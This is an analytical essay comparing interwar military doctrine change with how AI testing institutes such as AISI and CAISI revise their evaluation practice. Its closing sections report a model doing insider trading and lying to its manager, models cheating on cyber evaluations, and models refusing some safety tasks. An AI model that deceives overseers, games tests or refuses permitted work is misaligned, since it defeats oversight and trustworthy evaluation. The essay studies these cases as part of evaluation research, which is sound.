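# What interwar military innovation suggests about how AI safety institutes change their testing practice

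## What doctrine is, and what plays its part in AI testing

Military innovation between the world wars is one of the most closely studied subjects in military history. The major armed forces came out of the First World War with much the same new machines, including tanks, aircraft and radio, and had about twenty years to work out how to use them. Some did this well and others badly, and the difference strongly affected the campaigns of 1940 to 1942. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks, have a roughly similar problem, because the models keep changing and the institutes have to keep deciding how to test them.

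Doctrine is an organisation's settled rules for how it will use its means, such as tanks. The German rule that tanks fight in massed divisions, with motorised infantry and artillery keeping pace, was doctrine, and it grew out of deliberate study. The military historian Williamson Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, describes how General Hans von Seeckt set up fifty-seven committees after the defeat of 1918. Seeckt wanted to know what unforeseen situations the war had produced, how well prewar ideas had worked in them, what guidelines had emerged for the new weapons, and which problems remained unsolved.

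An innovation is a major change of doctrine and organisation, made mostly in peacetime. The US Navy's carrier doctrine is a standard example. According to Murray, officers worked it out at the Naval War College before the Navy had an operational carrier. An innovation can be harmful, which means it leaves the organisation less effective than before.

Adaptation is adjustment during operations in response to results. American bomber commanders entered the war believing that heavy bombers in formation could defend themselves. After severe losses over Germany in 1943, they sent long-range fighters to escort the bombers. Adaptation can be slow even when the evidence is easy to see. Murray writes that doctrine in the US Army Air Forces had become dogma, and that many people died because the service had to learn the same lessons several times.

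Peacetime change lacks even that correction. Murray borrows a comparison from the historian Michael Howard, in which a surgeon stops operating for twenty or thirty years and prepares to return by reading books and practising on rubber dummies. Nobody would expect the first operation to go well. Murray therefore sets a modest standard for military leaders. They will always get some things wrong, so they should aim to be less wrong than the opponent and then to adapt faster.

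### The interwar puzzle

| Technology | Who had it | Who built effective doctrine | Result, 1940–1942 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour | Britain, France, Germany | Germany | German armoured divisions broke through on the Meuse in May 1940; France signed an armistice in June |
| Aircraft carriers | Britain, Japan, United States | United States; Japan for massed strikes | Japanese carriers crippled the US battle line at Pearl Harbor in December 1941; US carrier aircraft sank four Japanese carriers at Midway in June 1942 |
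| Radar (from the mid-1930s) | Britain, Germany, United States | Britain, for air defence | Radar stations and a central reporting system steered British fighters towards German bombers in 1940 |

Equipment explains little of this. France had at least as many tanks as Germany in 1940, many with thicker armour, and German radar sets were as good as British ones. But Britain had a system of plotting rooms and controllers that turned a radar contact into an order to a fighter squadron.

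The carrier row is open to dispute. Owen Daniels, in *How revisiting naval aviation’s lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, argues that the Japanese navy failed to develop officers with aviation experience and that its hierarchy didn't recognize the carrier's value relative to the battleship. That is hard to reconcile with the same navy's use of six carriers in a single attack on Pearl Harbor. Daniels also credits luck for some of the American success. The loss of battleships at Pearl Harbor arguably forced the US Navy to rely on its carriers, and risky Japanese ship designs and tactics helped the Americans at Midway.

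Murray warns more generally that historians who start from the Meuse or Midway and work backwards find it easy to pick out the decisions that led there, and tend to leave out the accidents and the arguments that could have gone the other way. This warning applies to the whole table. Because of it, and because each campaign is only one trial, the last column is fairly weak evidence for the column before it. What the organisations did in the 1920s and 1930s is stronger evidence.

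Scholars disagree about why some of them did better, and a few of their terms need defining first. An external shock is an event outside the organisation's control, such as a defeat, a rival's advance or an incident, that discredits existing practice. A maverick, in the political scientist Barry Posen's sense, is an insider with unconventional ideas who is willing to work with outsiders to change the organisation. A sponsor is a person with authority who protects a new idea and gives it resources. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make decisions under rules and an umpire judges the results.

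Writers have applied the interwar cases to the military use of AI. Daniels wants the Pentagon to adopt AI the way the US Navy adopted carriers, by experimenting against a specific opponent under realistic conditions, winning over the bureaucracy, and promoting people who understand the technology. He also sees limits to the comparison, because a carrier was one platform in one service, whereas all the services use AI, and private companies rather than the military lead its development. No published study appears to have applied this history to the bodies that test AI models for danger. Applying it to them is an inference by analogy, which the historians' findings do not support by themselves.

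### Who does the testing

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. According to *Our Research Agenda*, AISI informs policymakers, helps turn research into international standards, and serves as an independent technical partner to the companies that build AI models. It tests models before and after release and tells developers what it finds.

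The AI Security Institute (AISI) began without statutory powers over developers and works with them by agreement. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written after about a year of testing, lists what outside evaluators need: a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch other safeguards off, technical discussions with the company's staff, and enough time. AISI could only request these. It also did not offer certificates, because it judged the science too young for anyone to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

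The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new list of tasks, set out in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration's preferred term for AI, though the older CAISI is still the handier name. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly the same as the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the latest change of name is little evidence of a change in practice.

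CAISI may make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed.

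It has no power of its own to stop a release. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) chooses the models using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch errors. Officials finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared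 in September, so outsiders could not check it either.

The administration's practice may be stricter than the order's text. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a Senate bill that would require approval before any advanced model is released, and they think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It is one of three bills, all still pending in early December 2026, that would let the government block dangerous models. CAISI itself has had a weak legal basis. A House committee did not advance a bill to write the centre into law until June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

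The centre is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and reports that by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press, which wrote the story, that the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will mute the centre's findings, while others expect it to bring prominence and perhaps money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior staff, which a White House official attributed to trouble coordinating with the Commerce Department.

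The large developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have safety teams that test their own models with more access than any outsider has. Each company publishes a safety framework, a policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. A safety team can recommend delay, but the company's leadership decides. Independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research work on terms set by the developer, and they cannot require it to provide a model or hold back a release. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, so demand for outside scrutiny is likely to grow.

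### One evaluation, from danger to score

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. AISI's published methods are detailed enough to follow an evaluation from start to finish, and cyberattack is a convenient example.

It begins with a suspected danger, such as someone of modest skill using a model to break into a water utility's network. The testers trace the path from the model to the harm and ask which skills the attacker lacks that the model might supply, such as finding a software flaw or writing a tool to exploit it. AISI calls this risk modelling and holds that without it nobody can translate a test result into an assessment of risk.

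Testers cannot attack a real utility, so they need a substitute. A common one is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. By the time AISI published its research agenda, it had built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, with tasks that increase in difficulty to roughly the level of a human expert.

The next part is elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability. Testers rewrite the instructions, adjust the settings that control how varied the model's answers are, and train it further on similar problems. They also get round its safeguards and add software that lets it run commands and try again after an error. How much of this they do can determine the result. Suppose a model captures the flag in one attempt out of twenty, on average. A tester who allows one attempt will record a failure 95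 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, a tester who allows twenty will see at least one success about 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability when testers tune it on the tasks they later score, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

Scoring is easy in this case because the model either finds the flag or does not. AISI also favours partial credit for intermediate steps, so that testers get warning before a model can do the whole task. The testers need a baseline from humans or earlier models.

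Someone then has to interpret the score. NIST treats this as a question of construct validity, which is whether a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. Accuracy on mathematics problems, for instance, is not the same as mathematical reasoning. In the cyber case, a low score might reflect a weak model or weak elicitation. It might also reflect the wrong choice of tasks, since AISI found that performance varies greatly between cyber domains. A high score is also hard to interpret, because a model that solves puzzles by itself may not help an unskilled attacker.

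An uplift study goes at that gap directly by comparing people doing a task with AI help and without it. Such studies are slow and expensive, so AISI planned its testing in tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If these suggest a relevant jump in ability, one to two weeks of manual work follow, with elicitation fitted to the model and some probing by experts.
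- Large jumps or worrying findings lead to several weeks of full expert testing, which can include an uplift study.

The bottom tier is the weak point, because a false negative there means nobody runs the higher tiers. AISI left open how often that happens. Guidance on both kinds of test is recent. CAISI first published a draft on automated tests, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed from CAISI in November 2026, as a draft open for comment until 22 February.

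### Which rules count as doctrine

Somebody applied a rule at each step of that test. One can reasonably call four kinds of rule a testing body's doctrine: rules about what to test, when to test it, how hard to try, and what result triggers action.

AISI's early testing priorities were misuse, effects on society, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards. It tested models before and after release, but thought it would be better to also test when a model overtakes the previous best during training, after a major update, and when outsiders discover new ways to draw out a model's abilities. It aimed to match its elicitation effort to the risk, with more specialised work where the worry is a determined and well-funded attacker. It wanted to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. It also wrote down its methods and the form of its headline claims before it received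 the model.

A new question set or a better automatic grader is equipment, like a better tank. It becomes part of a change in doctrine only when one of the four rules also changes. Moving the main round of tests from the weeks before release to the months of training would be an innovation. Raising the number of attempts halfway through a test because the first results look implausibly low would be adaptation.

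An interwar general staff could write most of its own doctrine, within limits set by treaties and budgets. AI testing bodies share control of theirs with others. AISI can decide how hard to test a model, but the developer's release date limits how long it has. In the United States, CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, while the NSA director sets the cyber threshold. Even when a result looks alarming, the company has formally kept the decision about release.

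## Four explanations of why armed forces change doctrine

Political scientists who study military innovation disagree mainly about who can change a service's doctrine. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017) follows Adam Grissom's 2006 survey in sorting their explanations into four groups. These attribute change to civilian leaders, contests within a single service, rivalry between services, or culture. Each is a causal account of what starts the change, who carries it through, and what may block it.

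### Posen: intervention from outside

*The Sources of Military Doctrine* (Posen, 1984) uses two theories to compare Britain, France and Germany between the wars. Organisation theory explains why doctrine usually stays the same. A service wants to protect its budget, manpower and independence, and officers who rose under the existing doctrine stand to lose status if it changes. A settled doctrine also reduces uncertainty, because everyone knows what to prepare for. In a later essay, summarised in a Niskanen Center commentary, Posen argued that armed forces face more uncertainty than other government agencies, partly because they get so few chances to practise realistically.

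Balance-of-power theory explains why doctrine sometimes changes anyway. When a rival state grows more dangerous, political leaders look into military questions they normally leave to officers. They have the authority to order a change but rarely the knowledge to design one, so they rely on mavericks for ideas and technical advice. Posen's best-known case is British air defence, where ministers decided in 1937 to put fighters ahead of the bombers the Royal Air Force (RAF) preferred.

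On this account, officers are the main obstacle to the change. It will not happen if political leaders feel safe, or if they are alarmed but can't find a competent insider to work with.

Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), in *Predicting Military Innovation*, turned these arguments into a hypothesis for intelligence analysts: armed forces will not innovate unless they have recently failed, have "slack" (uncommitted money and people), or face civilians who compel them to. Isaacson and colleagues point out that successful organisations have slack, so both failure and success are among the conditions that encourage innovation.

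### Rosen: a contest inside the service

Stephen Peter Rosen set out the main rival account in a 1988 article and a 1991 book. He defined a major innovation strictly, as a change that forces one of a service's main combat arms to alter how it operates and relates to the other arms, and to abandon or downgrade some of its traditional missions. Doing an accepted task better is only a reform. For a battle fleet, improving gunnery would be a reform, while building the fleet around carriers would be an innovation.

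Rosen argues in *Winning the Next War* that peacetime innovation begins when senior officers notice a broad change in the security environment. Detailed intelligence about an enemy matters much less. American naval officers in the 1920s knew little about the Japanese navy, but they knew that the United States had commitments across the Pacific and aircraft were improving. Officers use facts like these to develop a "theory of victory", in which they describe the war they expect to fight and their way of winning it. They then have to turn the theory into new tasks that people can train for.

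Rosen considers promotion the hardest part. A new way of fighting survives only if the younger officers who specialise in it can reach high rank, so its sponsors must create a career path for them, as the US Navy did for its aviators. *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco, 2025) quotes Rosen's description of these sponsors as senior officers "with traditional credentials". Their colleagues already respect them, and they can influence who gets promoted. The process takes many years because the younger officers need time to rise. It stops if their careers are blocked, which Rosen thinks happened to carrier aviation in the Royal Navy.

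Rosen gives a separate account of innovation in wartime, when there is plenty of feedback but a service may not know what to measure. The British Army used tanks from 1916, but he argues that their strategic value became clear only when the army began to judge operations by how much manpower they used up. American submarine crews changed their tactics quickly in the Pacific after the Navy replaced cautious commanders with younger ones. The Navy was much slower to work out how the loss of merchant ships was affecting Japan's economy. Rosen concludes that wartime innovation tends to arrive too late to matter much, and that most of the important work happens in peacetime.

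### What could decide between Posen and Rosen

Posen and Rosen disagree on three points. Posen thinks services need pressure from civilians to make a major change. Rosen thinks civilians can protect or speed up a change that is already under way but can seldom create a lasting one, because they do not control promotions. Posen thinks mavericks are useful to reformers, but Rosen thinks they often do harm. His example is Billy Mitchell, the American airman who campaigned publicly for air power and, in Rosen's view, hardened the resistance to it. Finally, Posen thinks defeat stimulates change, while Rosen thinks it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

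Posen and Rosen draw different conclusions from the same evidence on British air defence. Rosen argues that before ministers intervened, the RAF had already built much of the command, communications and warning system that radar later became part of. Both could be right, since the RAF may have built the network and ministers may have set the priority for fighters. In that case, the two scholars disagree partly about which of these was the innovation.

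More cases would help only if they were of the right kind, such as a change that civilians demanded and the service did not want. President Kennedy pressed the US Army to take counterinsurgency seriously in the early 1960s. According to Rosen, the Army formally complied but never made service as an adviser good for an officer's career. The change did not last. This is probably the best evidence for Rosen's explanation, although a defender of Posen could reply that guerrilla wars in distant countries did not threaten the United States enough to make its leaders insist on the change.

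It would also help to find services that changed without outside pressure. *An Army Transformed* (Nielsen 2010), a study of the US Army's recovery between the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991, concludes that leaders inside the organisation were essential, while outside developments usually had no determinate effect. This supports Rosen's account of who carries a change through, but it is less convincing on what starts one, because the Army was recovering from a lost war.

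Dates are the most direct evidence for or against Posen's explanation. If officers had written a new doctrine and begun to train for it before any politician took an interest, the explanation fails for that case. But officers sometimes revise doctrine to keep politicians away. The public record then contains no intervention, even though fear of one caused the change, and only private papers can show whether this happened.

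Isaacson and colleagues ran a formal test on three cases: the Israeli forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese army from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War of 1932–1935 between Bolivia and Paraguay. They found support for two of Rosen's conditions, senior advocates for a new idea and career paths open to reformers, but recent failure was only "possibly" an indicator. Because all three were cases of successful innovation, the test could not show whether armies that failed to innovate also had advocates and open careers.

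Rosen's explanation of why some changes last has much stronger evidence behind it than his explanation of why they begin when they do. Posen's emphasis on alarmed civilians remains a plausible explanation of the timing.

### Rivalry between services

A third group of scholars attributes doctrinal change to competition among armies, navies and air forces for money and missions. A budget cut or a new kind of weapon puts each service's share at risk, so service leaders adopt new doctrine to win a mission or to avoid losing one.

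Andrew Bacevich's *The Pentomic Era* (1986) describes the US Army in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower's defence policy favoured nuclear weapons and the Air Force that would deliver most of them. The Army reorganised each of its divisions into five "battle groups", supposedly suited to an atomic battlefield, and so presented itself as a modern service that deserved funds. It gave up the design within a few years. Competition between services for funds produces change, but it may favour changes that attract money over those that would help in battle.

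Harvey Sapolsky and Owen Cote take a more favourable view of rivalry between services. Both studied the US Navy's Polaris missile, which Navy leaders developed while the Air Force dominated the nuclear mission. Haelig (2017), in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, summarises the argument for expecting more innovation from rivalry between services than from rivalry within one. Services have roughly equal standing, so none can easily suppress another's idea, whereas a dominant branch can often suppress the ideas of a weaker branch in its own service.

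A single service's monopoly on the mission can block this process, as can civilian officials who regard competition as waste and stop it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight* reports Sapolsky's 1996 advice to let the services argue and keep money short. He thought nothing encouraged candour and creativity like "a very tight budget and a few smart rivals". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that organisations need slack to innovate. Perhaps spare money pays for experiments and scarcity makes leaders act on the results, but this would need testing.

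### Culture

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) explains doctrine by the beliefs of politicians and officers. In her account, politicians organise an army with the domestic balance of power in mind, and officers then decide what that army can do based on their existing beliefs about soldiers and war. French officers, for example, thought the short-service conscripts parliament gave them were fit only for a defensive doctrine. On this view, change starts with a political decision, but officers' beliefs determine its direction and rule out options that another army would have considered.

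Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff (2002) concentrate on how military culture itself changes. Senior leaders may set out to reshape it, an external shock may discredit it, or officers may copy the practices of other professional armed forces.

Culture seems to explain something that the other theories don't. Griffin cites Dima Adamsky's comparison of how three countries responded to precision weapons and digital sensors. The United States developed the technology. Soviet officers, whose country was least able to build it, were the first to conclude that it would change the character of war. Israel was the first to use it in combat, though for narrow battlefield purposes. No one would have expected that order from the technology or the threat.

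It is unclear what culture causes by itself. Griffin complains that hardly anyone in this group treats it as an independent cause. Kier states that it has "causal autonomy" and then qualifies the claim. More often, scholars use culture to explain what form a change took, and threats or technology to explain why it happened. Isaacson and colleagues left culture out of their hypotheses because they thought it had little predictive power. They mention a study of Chinese strategy whose author conceded that an ordinary balance-of-power theory would have predicted the same results.

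Combining Kier's argument with Farrell and Terriff's creates a further problem. If distinct cultures keep armies different and copying makes them alike, a scholar who accepts both can explain any outcome after the fact. A cultural explanation is testable only if it names the relevant beliefs before the change takes place.

### Change from below and the capacity to adopt

Grissom's main criticism in 2006 was that all four groups of explanations are top-down, with ministers or senior officers starting the change and everyone else receiving it. Haelig calls Rosen's theory "bottom-up", but this can only mean that the pressure comes from within the service, because he also describes Rosen's peacetime innovation as the work of senior officers.

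Many changes begin much lower in the ranks. Greco recalls that the German 88-millimetre gun was an anti-aircraft weapon until a front-line battery turned it on attacking tanks in 1938. In Afghanistan, an American marine named Floyd Holley, tired of searching for buried bombs with poor metal detectors and his bare hands, made a hooked stick out of bamboo, duct tape and a farmer's scythe. The Marine Corps mass-produced it. Typically, troops meet a problem their equipment or doctrine does not solve, someone improvises a solution, neighbouring units copy it, and headquarters eventually makes it standard.

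The last step often fails. Griffin describes Sergio Catignani's work on the British Army in Afghanistan, which found that good improvisation at lower levels can reduce the pressure for formal change because the units are coping. Nina Kollars found that American soldiers who built their own armoured "gun trucks" in Vietnam and Iraq formed effective informal networks to share the work, but these did not necessarily lead to anything permanent. Raphael Marcus describes a more encouraging case in Israel, where the army set up formal channels to collect tactical lessons from its fight with Hezbollah. A recent article in Small Wars Journal calls it a misconception that innovation from below creates lasting change. That is too strong, given the German gun and Holley's stick. Still, the evidence on change from below concerns adaptation more than innovation, and most of it comes from forces that were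 fighting at the time.

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) deals with a later stage, when others decide whether to adopt an innovation that somebody has already demonstrated. He argues that adoption depends on money and organisational capital. The money needed depends on the cost of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the technology. Organisational capital is an organisation's ability to absorb a disruptive change. Horowitz judges it by how much the organisation experiments, how narrowly it defines its main task, and how old it is, because older organisations accumulate people with the power to obstruct change.

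Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and organisational change, and few navies ever mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap but disrupts an armed group's established methods, and Horowitz found that older groups were slower to adopt it. His theory explains little about where new ideas come from, but it is useful because it draws attention to organisations that know what they ought to do but cannot do it.

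### Predictions about AI testing

Scholars in this field rarely try to prove one another wrong. Griffin calls them "remarkably conflict-averse", and Haelig recommends applying the theories piecemeal, which is sensible advice for an army but doesn't help establish which theory is false. Their jobs and funding may explain this reluctance. In *Organising Military Innovation*, Stott, Pendlebury and Tracey (2025) describe researchers who work close to the armed forces, often in think tanks and staff colleges, with funding that rewards practical use.

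The predictions below are meant to be easier to prove wrong. They are inferences by analogy that none of the scholars made. Only a change in a testing body's rules counts as a change of doctrine, so better software for an existing test does not.

The counterpart of the military's civilian leader is a minister or legislator for a safety institute, and the chief executive or board for a company's safety team. Nobody can yet observe a generation of testing specialists rising through the ranks, because AISI is only three years old and people in this field often change employers. A quicker sign is whether specialists in a new kind of test control test plans and budgets. The two-year limit in the table is arbitrary, but without some limit the prediction could never be shown to be wrong.

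| Explanation | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention from outside (Posen) | A testing body makes a major change to its rules only after alarmed ministers, legislators or company leaders press for it | Dated documents show that testers adopted the change before anyone with authority over them asked |
| Contest inside the organisation (Rosen) | A new kind of test lasts two years only where its specialists control test plans or budgets | The test is still standard after two years, though its specialists have left or remained junior |
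| Rivalry between services (Sapolsky, Cote) | A government body changes its rules sooner in fields where another agency could take over the work | It changes them as soon, or sooner, in fields that it has to itself |
| Culture (Kier) | After the release of the same new model, testing bodies change different rules, each in line with beliefs its staff had already published | They make the same changes, or changes at odds with what they had published |
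| Change from below (Grissom) | New practices appear in reports on individual tests before they appear in written policy | Leaders announce the main changes first, and testers then carry them out |
| Capacity to adopt (Horowitz) | Bodies with both a large budget and freedom to reorganise are the first to run uplift studies regularly | A small or rigid body runs them regularly before better-equipped ones do |

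One exception would weaken most of these explanations without refuting them. Isaacson and colleagues describe their indicators as probabilistic, and the same caution applies to a comparison with only a few testing bodies.

A change that ministers demanded and insiders then made last could also fit both Posen's and Rosen's explanations, so it would not help us choose between them. If testers changed their rules unprompted, that would count against Posen. A lasting change ordered from above would count against Rosen if nobody inside had gained any authority from it.

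The cultural prediction is testable because both bodies published their ideas early. AISI starts from risk modelling, while CAISI's parent agency, NIST, emphasises checking that a test measures what it should. If Kier's approach carries over, a new model that does far better than either body expected should lead AISI's staff to reconsider which dangers to test for, and CAISI's staff to reconsider how they measure them.

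The best way to examine rivalry is to compare tests within one organisation, so that differences in budget between organisations do not interfere. CAISI shares the assessment of cyber capability with the NSA, but no other agency has a comparable role in biology under the White House framework. If rivalry matters, CAISI should revise its cyber tests sooner than its biological ones. However, cyber tests are also quicker to run and easier to score, which could produce the same pattern without rivalry.

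Testing Horowitz's prediction requires separating what a body recommends from what it does. CAISI is small, but its draft guidance on uplift studies does not contradict the prediction, because writing guidance costs far less than recruiting participants and running the experiment. A lack of published studies from CAISI would not support the prediction either, because the centre is reportedly silent about its research.

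## What institutes and companies have changed in their testing since 2023

AISI has published far more about its methods than CAISI has, so it is the best place to start checking these predictions. But AISI wrote almost all of that record itself and chose which reasons for each change to make public. It also keeps some details secret so that nobody can prepare a model for the tests.

### From four methods to three tiers

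The baseline is AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), which came out in February, three months after the institute opened. AISI had about two dozen researchers and planned to use four methods: question sets with automatic scoring, experts who probe a model and try to break its safeguards, uplift studies, and tests of agents (AI systems that make plans and use tools such as web browsers). The experts used the broad, shallow results from the question sets to decide where to look. AISI chose which models to test by estimating each model's risk, mainly from how much computing power was used to train it and how accessible it would be.

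Its early evidence relied heavily on expert opinion. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, specialists from the security company Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into tasks and judged how well language models did each one. They had no comparison group of people working without a model. In another demonstration, which METR helped to prepare, an agent tried to steal a student volunteer's login details. It researched the student accurately and drafted an email, but couldn't finish setting up an account to send it from.

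By October 2024 AISI was testing models before release and had too little time to do everything, so it set out three tiers of testing, from a few days of automated tests to several weeks of expert work. In February experts had used automated tests to decide where to look, and now the results also helped determine whether experts would look at all. AISI warned in the same document against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, which is hard to reconcile with using them this way. It justified the approach by noting that automated tests can cover many dangers, whereas experts are expensive and usually try each scenario only once. AISI also called the tiers an ideal that it was still working towards, so some tests from that period probably did not follow them.

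In the same eight months, AISI started to design tests around specific paths to harm, and its societal impacts team began to consider crime and social destabilisation.

The government made a larger change to what AISI tests. In 2024 AISI had tested for social bias. When researchers told a model that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, it recommended a career as a diplomat 93 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they said the parents were less affluent. When the government announced the institute's new name in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In its review of the year that December, AISI described the result as a clearer and more focused remit. The summary of its main publication that month lists persuasion, emotional reliance on AI and agents trusted with money among the effects on society, but does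 not mention bias.

### How models overtook the tests

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of work on more than 30 AI systems. AISI sorts its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9 per cent of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. The figure was just over 10 per cent in early 2024 and 50 per cent by late 2025.

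The harder tests did not last much longer, as two AISI reports from spring 2026 show. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests on a model that Anthropic announced in April. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives results for a newer version of that model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
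|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cyber tasks | None completed before April 2025 | 73% completed, April 2026 |
| Six cyber tasks that would take an expert over 8 hours | – | All six completed on every attempt, May 2026 |
| "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network | First completed in April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts, May 2026 |
| "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial systems | Not completed, April 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts, May 2026 |
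| Software tasks that would take an expert an hour or more | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below PhD-level experts, 2022 | Up to 60% above the experts' score, 2025 |
| Eleven simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |

The six long cyber tasks can no longer separate the best models from one another, but the biology questions still can. The experts scored only 38 per cent on them, so a score 60 per cent higher than theirs is about 61 per cent, which leaves room for improvement. AISI has lost the human comparison on these questions, though. Once a model does better than the experts, a further gain is weak evidence of how much more dangerous it has become.

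"The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI built them because capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In December 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with such environments. In one range with nine flags, they increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but seldom the other two. AISI published results for seven models on its two main ranges in March 2026, and models had completed both ranges by the middle of May.

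Between the April and May results, AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. The newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" twice as often and also completed "Cooling Tower". A tester who examined each named model only once would have missed this change. AISI had already said in 2024 that it would be better to test again after major updates, and the newer checkpoint provided a measured example of the reason.

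AISI was cautious about what it concluded when a model completed a range, because its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. The results showed that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but not how likely it was to succeed against a well-defended one. In May, AISI was still developing new ranges with monitoring and staff who respond to intrusions.

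Scoring has also become harder. A captured flag used to be good evidence that a model had the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers now have to check how the model got the flag. AISI had already begun in 2025 to study transcripts, which record everything an agent does during a test. In October 2026 it released a tool to help evaluators follow them.

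### How hard to try

AISI used to limit each test attempt to a fixed number of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The usual limit in its cyber series was 2.5 million. A cap kept tests affordable and comparable. It also seemed to make little difference to the results because, as AISI explained in March 2026, models given more tokens mostly lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from errors.

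Newer models made better use of the extra tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the middle of 2026, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its narrow cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. Tasks that take a human longer generally take an agent more tokens, so a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first. The tester then records a failure, although the model might have succeeded with more tokens. The effect is strongest where a model can check its own work, as in programming. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

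AISI now tests at several budgets and reports how the score changes between them. It is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result, and whether low-budget runs can predict the results of high-budget ones.

The April tests of Mythos Preview already allowed up to 50 million tokens for expert-level tasks and 100 million for the ranges, about three months before AISI described testing at several token budgets as its normal method. Grissom's argument about change from below would predict that practice changes before guidance, although at a small institute the same people may well run the tests and write the guidance.

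AISI kept the old cap of 2.5 million tokens only for estimating how fast cyber ability was growing. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of eight months, and the models it tested that spring were well above the new trend. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a figure. But the cap also distorts the comparison between older and newer models that it was meant to protect, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens. Harder tasks would be a better solution, but they take time to build.

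Besides budget, elicitation depends on the tools and instructions a model is given. For the trends report, AISI staff spent two weeks improving these for one leading model, using a separate set of practice tasks. Its success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens as before to reach a 25 per cent success rate on the practice tasks. When testers skip this work, their results may therefore depend as much on their methods as on the model's abilities.

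### From ability to behaviour

Capability evaluations don't measure what a model will do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. AISI knew about this gap from the start. At the 2023 summit it showed a demonstration by Apollo Research in which a model managed a fictional company's investments. The model had been told that insider trading was illegal, but when put under pressure and given an inside tip, it bought the shares 70 per cent of the time. It often lied to its manager about this afterwards.

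In November 2025, AISI published alignment tests of newly released Anthropic models. Alignment tests examine a model's tendencies, and these examined whether the models would sabotage AI safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. AISI found no sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to do certain safety tasks.

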